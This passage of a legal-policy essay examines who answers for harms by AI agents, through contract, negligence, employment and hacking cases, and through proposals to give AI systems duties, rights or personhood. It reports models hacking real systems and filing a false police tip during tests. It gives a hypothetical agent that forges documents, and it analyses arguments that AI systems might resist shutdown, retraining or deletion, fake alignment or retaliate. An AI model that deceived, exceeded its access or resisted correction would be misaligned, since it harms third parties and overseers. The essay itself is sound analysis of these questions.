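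An AI system that met the test would still have a stronger case for duties of its own, or for limited personality like a company's, than for rights held for its own sake, which Happy's lawyers sought for her. The New York majority's worry about the consequences of granting such rights might weigh more heavily against AI than against elephants. Businesses run many copies of the same model, and a judge who freed one would have to explain what should happen to the rest.

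Better evidence of inner life probably won't settle the matter either. Unrebutted testimony from leading scientists did not help Happy, and testimony about AI would very likely be rebutted. Bruno's signs "KEY OUT" impressed Justice Welch because a chimpanzee has little reason to make them unless it wants to leave. A language model has learned from human writing that includes pleas for freedom, so the same words from a model are much weaker evidence of a wish to leave.

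The river cases suggest that an AI system could gain legal status for reasons other than its abilities. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that consults an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, or a community whose language and history an AI has kept and taught for generations. The family or community might come to regard the system as an ancestor and ask a legislature to protect it. Like the Whanganui claim, their request would have human claimants, a single identifiable entity and people ready to act as guardians. It would also face opposition that the river did not, since a few American states have already passed laws that deny personhood to both animals and AI systems.

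## Who answers today for what an AI agent does

When an AI system causes a loss, judges who refuse to treat it as a person still have to decide who pays. They rely on rules about contracts, carelessness, delegation and defective goods, most of which are older than AI. Each rule has its own test for which person or company is responsible.

### Contracts that software makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 American states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as any program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can make a contract for their users even if no human knew what the programs did or looked at the terms. The drafters thought of these programs as tools, but they wrote that AI might one day let programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

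Section 14 settles whether a contract exists, but it does little for a user whose program has agreed to absurd terms. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced that problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own software supplied many of the orders there. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut that software off from outside price data, leaving few orders on the exchange. The trading company B2C2 had set its program's fallback price at about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. The exchange then automatically bought ether at that price to close out some customers' loans. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

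Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake about the price. It had to show that B2C2 knew of the mistake, but only programs had taken part in the trades. Four of the five judges looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, from the time he wrote the software until the trades went through. The programmer had not expected anybody to trade at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was in breach for cancelling them. Jonathan Mance dissented and would have reversed the trades, because he thought any honest trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

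The majority's method suits a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, because the programmer has in effect decided in advance what it will do. The method works poorly for AI agents because the people who train a language model do not choose the terms it will offer a particular seller, and often nobody has any belief about the deal.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

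A person who relies on a false statement can sue for negligence if the speaker had a duty to take care and did not. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the answer linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

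Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one page of the site against another. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

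*Moffatt v. Air Canada* binds no other court. Rivers read the airline's argument as treating the chatbot as a separate entity, but the airline did not use that wording. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since a company is normally responsible for what its employees tell customers.

Moffatt won because he had relied on what the chatbot told him. OpenAI won a 2025 defamation case in Georgia over ChatGPT's false statement to a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed the statement, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

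### The software company as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

American employment discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let his claims of discriminatory effects proceed, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) highlights her finding that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying employers' criteria by rote. Lin also saw nothing in the statutes that distinguishes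 delegating work to an automated agent from delegating it to a live human.

The agent in this theory is Workday, which is already a legal person, so the case does not treat an AI system as an agent. But the more decisions a product makes, the more its seller may have to answer for.

One objection is that a legal agent works under the principal's control, while employers cannot see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the principal rarely uses it. Employers can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override a rejection. Chang would distinguish agents from suppliers by how much weight their software carries in the decision, so a company that sold a plain database would not be an agent. Workday has also challenged a related part of the case for relying on a federal agency's views, to which courts no longer have to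 defer. Chang thinks this challenge does not defeat the agency theory, because that theory comes from the statute and the common law.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that her latest ruling on the claims themselves, on 22 June 2026, let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from the state. In its reply of 10 November, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March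 2027. She has not yet decided whether Workday was in fact an agent, or whether its software discriminated against anyone.

### Defective products

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a defect, in principle without proving carelessness. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In the Florida case where a company claimed constitutional protection for its chatbot's "speech", the judge allowed product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas its chatbots expressed.

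Juries can also divide the blame. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, reached for a dropped phone and hit a parked car, killing a woman standing beside it. Tesla argued that the driver was at fault. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and also ordered the company to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

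### What legislatures have added

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They keep every other defence, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was to blame. The statute therefore rules out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada, but the injured person still has to prove that the defendant is liable. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since 1 October from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

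The European Union widened product liability instead. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that an update or the system's own learning causes after the sale, while the manufacturer still controls the product. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a judge can presume the defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or, failing that, certain other firms in the supply chain. Only individuals can claim, so the directive does not compensate a business that loses money because of someone's AI agent. Individuals can claim only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional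 use.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure that would have helped such a business, an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under it, judges would in some circumstances have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault still depend on each country's own law.

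Britain has decided in advance who is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may legally drive itself only if a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, has become its "authorised self-driving entity" and taken responsibility for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving. If the car breaks the rules, regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. A 2018 Act already makes the insurer pay injured people first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The scheme can work because cars need approval to use public roads, which lets the state insist on a responsible company first, whereas nobody needs approval to start a software agent.

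### Amazon's case against a shopping agent

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an AI assistant that shops for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon tried and failed to keep the assistant out of its store, then sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. She thought the assistant needed Amazon's permission even if Amazon's customers had allowed it in, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

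The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. Only the browser on the user's machine, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon's servers, so the user "accesses" Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant could not itself gain access, because the statute concerns access by a person. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

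*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it is. So a more advanced assistant would not have changed the result.

The judges limited the ruling to access under these two statutes. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds for the assistant's actions, including under tort law, which covers civil wrongs. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

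Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges. Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and users who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated terms Amazon's customers had agreed to.

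The notice shows that users are left exposed, because a user who is treated as entering the store is also the one who breaks its terms. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the shoppers, and notes that the court expressly preserved Amazon's power to regulate them through its terms of service. Goldman also expects judges to look more closely at how much each software provider does, and to treat the provider as the actor once its involvement passes a threshold that nobody has yet defined.

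Lin has already found such a line for hiring, at least for deciding whether a claim can go to trial. Workday's software and Perplexity's servers both steer what happens, but Lin asked who took part in a decision, while the Ninth Circuit asked who entered a computer. The same software company could therefore be responsible under one statute but not under another.

### Who took the blame for the 2026 incidents

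In several of the best-known incidents of 2026, the developers were running the agents, so there was no separate user to blame. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

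The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later company report. The same outside partner had built all the tests, in which the models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards and were told they were in a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration but did not entirely excuse the models, calling their actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. It notified everyone affected.

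On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police without hacking anything. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site, where it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms on another government site when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police, who had treated the tip as spam, called the delay unacceptable and directed that complaint at the company, not the model.

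Blame in these cases came from the company's own reports and from public criticism. The false tip would have been hard to prosecute, because offences of false reporting generally require a person who knows that the report is false, and apparently no human knew about this one until much later. A person who knowingly submitted the same tip could face prosecution. Civil law offers little remedy either, since a tip that the police discard as spam causes them almost no loss.

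### An agent that cheats a seller

Suppose a bakery owner tells an AI agent to buy a month's flour as cheaply as possible. One company sells the agent, which runs on another company's model. The agent finds a mill that gives charities a discount, tells the mill the bakery is a charity, attaches a certificate it made up, and pays $1,000 for flour that normally costs $3,000. The owner knows nothing about this until the mill complains.

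The mill has a contract with the bakery, and under section 14 the bakery's owner cannot avoid it on the ground that no human read the emails. The mill's easiest remedy also comes from contract law. A false statement about something important usually lets the other side cancel the contract, even if nobody meant to deceive, and the mill could then reclaim the flour or its value. It would not need the method from *Quoine*, under which the court would have to examine the beliefs of programmers who had never heard of the mill.

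Fraud is harder to prove, because somebody must have known the statement was false. If a human buyer had lied for the bakery, the owner would usually be liable, even without knowing of the lie. But that rule applies to legal agents, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of the field, says a computer program cannot be one. A judge might extend the rule anyway, since owners could otherwise avoid liability for fraud by replacing employees with software. A criminal prosecution would be harder, because criminal fraud requires intent to defraud and no human had it.

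The mill could also argue that the owner was careless to let the agent send emails unchecked. A judge who followed *Moffatt* would treat the emails as the bakery's own words. A negligence claim against the company that sold the agent, or the one that trained the model, would be harder, because many American courts refuse to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. But those companies would have some trouble arguing that the lie was unforeseeable, now that Anthropic has published an account of a model entering false information on a police website.

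The other rules add little. Product liability does not normally cover money lost in a bad deal. Mobley's theory depends on statutes about employers. If the mill's website banned AI agents, the bakery might have broken the site's terms. But after the Perplexity ruling, a hacking claim against the agent's seller would probably fail if the agent worked through the owner's browser. In California, AB 316 would stop all three defendants from arguing that the AI caused the loss on its own. The mill would most likely get its $2,000 from the bakery, and nobody would be convicted of a crime.

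### Where the accountability gap opens

An accountability gap occurs when an AI system causes harm and no person or company can be made to answer for it. The mill avoided one because it had a contract with somebody it could find. Small changes to the story would leave it without such a contract.

Suppose the agent also posts false reports that a rival mill's flour is contaminated, hoping to push prices down. The rival has no contract with the bakery and has to prove that somebody was at fault. The owner gave a harmless instruction, and the developers may have tested the agent thoroughly and never seen anything like it. AB 316 lets them all raise these points in their defense. The law leaves many victims of unforeseeable accidents without compensation, but if an employee had posted the reports to help the business, the bakery would probably have to pay, however careful it had been. That automatic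 liability does not apply to software.

A gap in liability can also arise when several parties contribute to a harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts subordinate agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The victim cannot sue the agents. The user's request was too general to count as an act of copying or to show knowledge of infringement, and the user could not supervise the copying. The developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses.

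Mukherjee and Chang call this an "accountability chasm", which seems too strong for their example. A user who can stop an agent at any time can supervise it to some extent, and a company that built the subordinate agents to collect whatever they could reach would have difficulty claiming it wasn't involved. The practical problem is proof, because the victim needs records from several companies to show which of them caused the copying, and each has a reason to blame the others. Few people would bother for a small loss. The EU's presumptions make proof easier, but only for the individuals and kinds of damage that the directive covers.

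In the last kind of case, the agent has no identifiable owner. Someone might start the flour-buying agent from a stolen account, or die and leave it running, as in Leibo and colleagues' example. The mill would then have a valid claim against a person it could not name or reach. Maritime law dealt with this problem by letting claimants sue the ship. AB 316 cannot help, because it only removes a defence and so requires a defendant, and the British rule for cars works only where someone needed permission in advance. The mill could still try to sue the model's developer, but its claim would be weak if the model is free to download and the agent is one of thousands of unconnected uses.

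## Proposals to give AI agents duties, rights or legal personality

One reason scholars propose a new legal status for AI systems is that someone like the mill can have a valid claim and nobody to bring it against. Another is the fear that a system might resist when its developer tries to switch it off. The proposals range from giving AI systems duties without any rights to giving them the rights of a human being, and their supporters disagree about which would make people safer.

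### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots and civil liability by 396 votes to 123. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several ways of paying for damage that robots cause, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last option was to create, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was not binding, and it did not say where a robot would get the money, though the fund and the insurance were the obvious sources.

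According to the essay *Tool or Colleague?*, hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter to the Commission in April 2018 that called legal personality for robots inappropriate "whatever the legal status model". They argued that treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights, and that treating it like a company would not work because people direct companies. The second argument rests on how companies have worked so far, and a legislature could meet it by requiring a human representative, as the Argentine bill does. The signatories also thought Parliament had overrated the robots of the day, an objection that weakens as the technology improves.

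The Commission never proposed the status. In November 2019 an expert group it had convened advised against it, because lawyers could generally trace harm to an existing person, and where they could not, new rules for people would work better than creating a new kind of legal person. The experts added that an electronic person would need funds to compensate victims. This would in effect cap liability at the size of the fund, and victims would then try to reach the people behind the electronic person, as the creditors of failed companies do. In October 2020 Parliament declared that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". It had changed its mind in less than four years, while AI was improving quickly.

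### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Companies would have to design agents to serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The duties would be about as broad as a human's, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. The article calls an agent without such limits an "AI henchman". The bakery's flour-buying agent behaved like one when it forged a charity certificate to get a discount.

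The duties have to fall on the agent itself because fraud statutes bind persons. Software that lies therefore itself breaks no law, so an instruction to "follow the law" would leave it free to lie. Placing duties on the agent sets a standard for its conduct without deciding whether it can own anything.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments. An official can refuse an unlawful order, but a government staffed with AI agents that obey such orders would lose that check. Lawsuits against governments are a weak remedy because immunity rules protect officials and the state from many claims. They therefore favour requirements that apply before an agent starts work, as well as penalties afterwards. Their scheme gives injured people no new source of compensation beyond suing the humans and companies responsible. They would accept holding those defendants liable roughly as employers are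 for their employees.

Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can already read and reason about statutes with some reliability, and they expect future agents to keep track of changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Critics accept this but doubt that training can make obedience last, citing experiments in which capable agents knowingly broke rules to protect their goals. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents will not follow the law by default, and argue that this is why they should be required to. Nobody yet has a training method that makes obedience last, and a legal requirement would not create one, though it could keep an agent out of a government office until one exists. Even an agent firmly committed to the law could break it because of a factual mistake. For example, Claude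 Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library after being told in its instructions that it was in a simulation.

Law-following AI has drawn interest from people who otherwise disagree about the legal status of AI systems. The contributors to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, include Peter Salib, who wants AI systems to be able to own property and make contracts, and Mihailis Diamantis, who co-wrote the best-known article against making them legal persons.

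### Using the system's conduct as evidence against people

Mukherjee and Chang would give AI systems no legal status. Under their theory of "operational agency", a court would judge the people who built, adapted, deployed or used a system by examining how it behaved. The system's pursuit of a goal would stand in for intent, its predictions would stand in for foresight, and its safety features would show how much care those people took. The court would then use a causal diagram to link each person's choices to the harm and divide the blame.

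If the rival mill, whose flour the bakery's agent falsely called contaminated, sued on this theory, the agent's records might show that it expected the reports to push prices down and knew it had no evidence for them. They might also show that the seller had put no check on what the agent could post in public. A court could treat the agent's expectation and knowledge as a sign that such harm was foreseeable, and the missing check as a lack of care.

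The weak point is inferring a human's foresight from the system's. An agent may predict a consequence that its developer never imagined, so a judge who equated the two would be assuming what the rival has to prove. Mukherjee and Chang call their fiction "permeable" because the judge is supposed to look through the system to the human choices behind it. They also let defendants use the evidence, so a developer with thorough safeguards could escape liability, and the rival would still get nothing if everyone had been careful.

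A register of AI agents would address the problem of finding the defendant. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified persons. Software would check the agent's legal limits each time it acted, and revoking its authority would work as a "legal kill switch". Blycha and colleagues accept that agents outside the register would remain a problem. Someone who starts an agent from a stolen account is unlikely to register it, but a supplier that dealt only with registered agents would refuse its orders.

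### Trade as a way to avoid conflict

The boldest proposal is in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher concerned with human survival. They would let highly capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs done to them, as companies can. Salib and Goldstein do not assume that such systems are conscious. They consider systems that can plan strategically, have goals somewhat different from their owners', and are powerful enough to have some chance of escaping control but not to be sure of succeeding.

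Under present law, the developer owns such a system and may delete or retrain it, with the state's help if necessary. The developer usually has good reason to do so, because a replacement that shares 80% of its goals is worth more to it than a system that shares 40%. The system has reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its own goal after it is shut down. The developer keeps the benefit of the shutdown, but everyone who might side with the developer shares the risk that the system will retaliate.

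Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking means shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For AIs, it means doing anything that would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. The first number in each cell of the table is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'. The sizes of the payoffs are illustrative, and the argument depends on their order.

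| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore AIs, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

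Salib and Goldstein argue that imposing duties on AI systems doesn't help, because a system that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose. A bare right not to be deleted might help. Humans would then keep the AIs in existence but make them work almost entirely for humans, with payoffs of 1,500 to the AIs and 3,500 to the humans. The AIs would obey because they would get only 1,000 by fighting.

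This peace depends heavily on the numbers. AIs obey only if they get more than 1,000, and humans prefer the arrangement to leaving the AIs alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both shares come out of what a one-sided attack would have yielded, so that amount must exceed 4,000. If it is 3,999, the dilemma remains but no division satisfies both sides. The promise is also hard to believe, because every improvement in the AIs' treatment leaves humans with less. Humans who expect AIs to grow stronger would have a reason to attack early.

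Contracts avoid this because both sides gain from each bargain. For example, humans might give an AI system computing power to use for its own purposes in return for a cure for a type of cancer. A court cannot enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue. But it can enforce thousands of small deals, and a side that attacked the other would lose all future deals.

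In the table, each side gets 3,000 from peace, so trade would have to add more than 2,000 to make peace better than a surprise attack. Even then, a side that expected to be attacked would do better by attacking (1,000 against 0). Trade can therefore remove the temptation to attack a peaceful partner, but not the danger that the two sides attack each other out of mistrust.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal assumes that humans will have something to sell to AIs. They defend this assumption with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AIs did every task better, they might gain most by spending their limited time on the most valuable work and buying the rest from humans. That makes some trade likely, but the gains might not outweigh what an AI could get by taking the land and energy that humans use. The article excludes systems that could reliably overpower humanity, because those might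 need nothing from humans.

Other advocates of AI rights think contracts are not enough. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, point out that a state can dissolve a company-like legal person at its discretion. They suggest that securing a system's cooperation when its existence is at stake may require rights that the state cannot withdraw. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, calling for a right to modify oneself and protection from any outside interference without consent. Otherwise, it argues, systems will fake agreement with human values and secretly plan a takeover. Salib and Goldstein would reply that such protections demand so much of humans that AIs would not trust humans to keep them.

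### Suing an agent that has no owner

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose deciding case by case which parts of legal personhood an AI agent needs. They compare this to land, where a person may have a right to use a field but not to sell it. An agent that outlived its owner might get "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning a court could penalise it, for example by seizing its money, but it could not vote.

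The idea of suing an AI system itself comes from the arrest of ships. Alexander and colleagues object that suing a ship never made it a legal person. Leibo and colleagues could accept this without weakening their argument much, since they judge a legal status by its practical effects.

Ownerless agents may also be rarer than the example suggests. When an owner dies, the software and its account normally pass to heirs, or to the state if there are none, so a claimant can often find an owner. The remaining cases are agents released anonymously, whose money is probably the hardest for a court to reach.

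### Recognition as a natural person, with an off-switch

Alexander and colleagues reserve the most far-reaching status for systems advanced and individually distinct enough to resemble humans. These systems would receive a "legal identity", the United Nations' term for a state's recognition that somebody is a person, usually granted when a birth is registered. This recognition automatically brings basic rights, including the right to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

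The obvious objection is that nobody could switch off a system with a right to life. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark have voiced versions of it. Alexander and Simon first circulated their reply in October 2026. It does not cover company-like persons, which a state can dissolve anyway, or current language models, which they think fall short of natural personhood.

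They argue that human rights treaties, which protect the right to life and security, require governments to protect people from dangerous AI. A person-like AI system would have a competing right to go on existing. Deleting it would violate that right, but suspending it while storing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its current state would not, because somebody could restart it. They therefore think the law should treat suspension like quarantine, involuntary commitment or detention before trial, not like an execution. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, where both authors work, makes a similar comparison: "we put humans in jail all the time, why not AI?" Detaining people in these ways is lawful if the process is fair and someone reviews the detention.

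The reply rebuts the claim that rights would forbid an off-switch. Requiring a hearing need not cause a dangerous delay either, since officials can often quarantine or commit a person first and hold the hearing afterwards. The reply is weaker for a system that never becomes safe to restart. For that system, permanent storage with periodic reviews would differ little from deletion, and somebody would have to pay for the storage.

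The argument is harder to apply to retraining. Developers retrain models far more often than they face an emergency, and altering a person's goals without consent has no easy parallel in quarantine law. A government that accepted Alexander and Simon's reasoning could keep the power to shut models down but lose the ordinary way of correcting them.

### The fear that companies would hide behind AI persons

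In 2017, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant responded to the European Parliament's idea. They accepted that the law could make an AI system a person but argued that it should not, because people could use the artificial person to shield themselves from liability, and anyone it harmed could have no effective way to hold it to account.

Separate legal personality has already shielded the members of an organisation from its debts. The International Tin Council, which governments set up to steady the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the governments, and in 1989 the House of Lords held that the governments did not have to pay, because the council was a separate legal person. A small firm that set up an AI person could hope to avoid the AI's debts in the same way.

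Companies already invoke free-speech protection for their chatbots while disclaiming responsibility for the chatbots' output. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, report that OpenAI, sued over the suicide of a sixteen-year-old, invoked constitutional protection for speech in the same document in which it argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is". xAI told a Colorado court that the output of its chatbot Grok is protected speech. Yet when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI attributed the posts to a code update independent of the model, and the apology appeared under Grok's name. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, draw a wider lesson from company law, arguing that corporate rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters.

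Supporters of legal personality can reply that it need not replace human liability. A statute could make the agent liable alongside its developer and user, and require insurance, which the 2017 resolution also suggested. But Claudio Zucca argues in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog that the risk is hard to pool, because many AI entities run on the same model and one defect can cause harm through all of them at once. Zucca concludes that the model developer's incentives matter most, though under current rules the developer bears only a small share of such losses.

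Salib and Goldstein answer the objection differently, arguing that rules for holding humans accountable will fail once AI systems can act without human oversight. A liability shield matters less for such systems, because there may be no human who would otherwise be liable. The objection is therefore strongest against legal personality for ordinary commercial agents, which have identifiable sellers and users. Those are also the agents that someone would have a financial reason to make legal persons.

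### Copying, consciousness and control

Neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, who leads the AI-risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, oppose nearly every kind of AI right. They argue that a natural person must have a single stream of experience that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. Current systems run as many copies at once, so even if something in them were conscious, there might be no lasting individual to hold the rights.

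This argument applies to legal identity but not to the proposals for contracts or seizure, which do not depend on consciousness. The disagreement with Alexander and Simon is also smaller than it looks, because they too list sentience among the usual criteria for natural personhood, and both pairs would like to avoid the problem. Hoel and Aguirre recommend "qualiaphobic" systems, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, and Alexander and Simon say a ban on building person-like systems may well be the best plan.

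Copying is a more general problem. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, notes that an AI system with a vote could clone itself until it outvoted humanity. Leibo and colleagues would leave the vote out of the bundle, and companies have done business for centuries without one. But copying complicates even modest rights. If one copy of a model signs a contract and another breaks it, a court has to decide whether they are the same party. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest that copies with identical goals may act as a single decision-maker. The register entry or cryptographic address that Leibo and colleagues propose would settle whom to sue, but not whether the other copies owe anything.

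Hoel's main argument is that giving AI rights means giving up some control over it, because rights exist to free their holder from other people's control. Hoel expects a ratchet in which AI systems use each right to get the next, because, unlike companies, they can argue eloquently for their own rights.

The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* separates "thin" personhood, the power to own, contract and sue, from "thick" personhood, which includes political rights. It places companies in the thin group, without free speech rights. American companies have moved well beyond that, since *Citizens United* protects their political spending. Alexander and colleagues are right that this brought companies no closer to being natural persons. But a system that could finance election campaigns could have a great deal of power without being a natural person, so their reply does not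 answer the most realistic part of Hoel's worry.

Salib and Goldstein would not dispute that rights give AI systems power, but they argue that a capable system will have power anyway, and that a system with property has something to lose. The two sides disagree mainly about whether humans can keep control without giving AI systems rights. If they can, Hoel and Aguirre's approach is safer, but if they can't, forbidding rights would rule out bargaining.

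### What would have to change in the law

| Proposal | What the system gets | Who pays for harm | What would make it attractive | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic person | Liability for damage | Its own fund or insurance | Harm that nobody can trace to a person | Statute |
| Law-following AI | Duties only | People and companies, as now | An agent that breaks the law for an official | Statute for the duties; neither for the design |
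| Operational agency | Nothing | People and companies at fault | Harm involving several companies | Court |
| Registered legal object | An entry in a register | The registered person | Widespread fraud by anonymous agents | Neither at first; statute to make it compulsory |
| Private-law rights | Contracts, property, lawsuits | The system | A system that can resist shutdown | Statute |
| Ship-style liability | An address and liability | The agent's seized capital | Harm by an agent with no traceable owner | Statute, most likely |
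| Legal identity | Fundamental rights and duties | The system | A system that many people treat as somebody | Court or statute |

Developers can design agents to follow the law without a court ruling or statute, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading companies already instruct their agents to obey the law. Governments could also require law-following design in the software they buy. A register of agents can begin with businesses that refuse to deal with unregistered ones. Judges could use Mukherjee and Chang's evidence in the next suitable lawsuit.

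Legal identity is the only ambitious status that a court could in theory grant without legislation, because the law recognises natural persons rather than creating them. Lawyers for Happy the elephant argued similarly that judges could recognise a right to liberty without waiting for the legislature, but they lost.

The proposals that could take effect soonest therefore give the AI system no rights. Private-law rights look likely to take much longer, since a legislature would have to vote for them openly. But companies already hold those rights, and Hoel calls letting AI systems run companies a "massive shortcut" to them.

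## Companies run by AI systems

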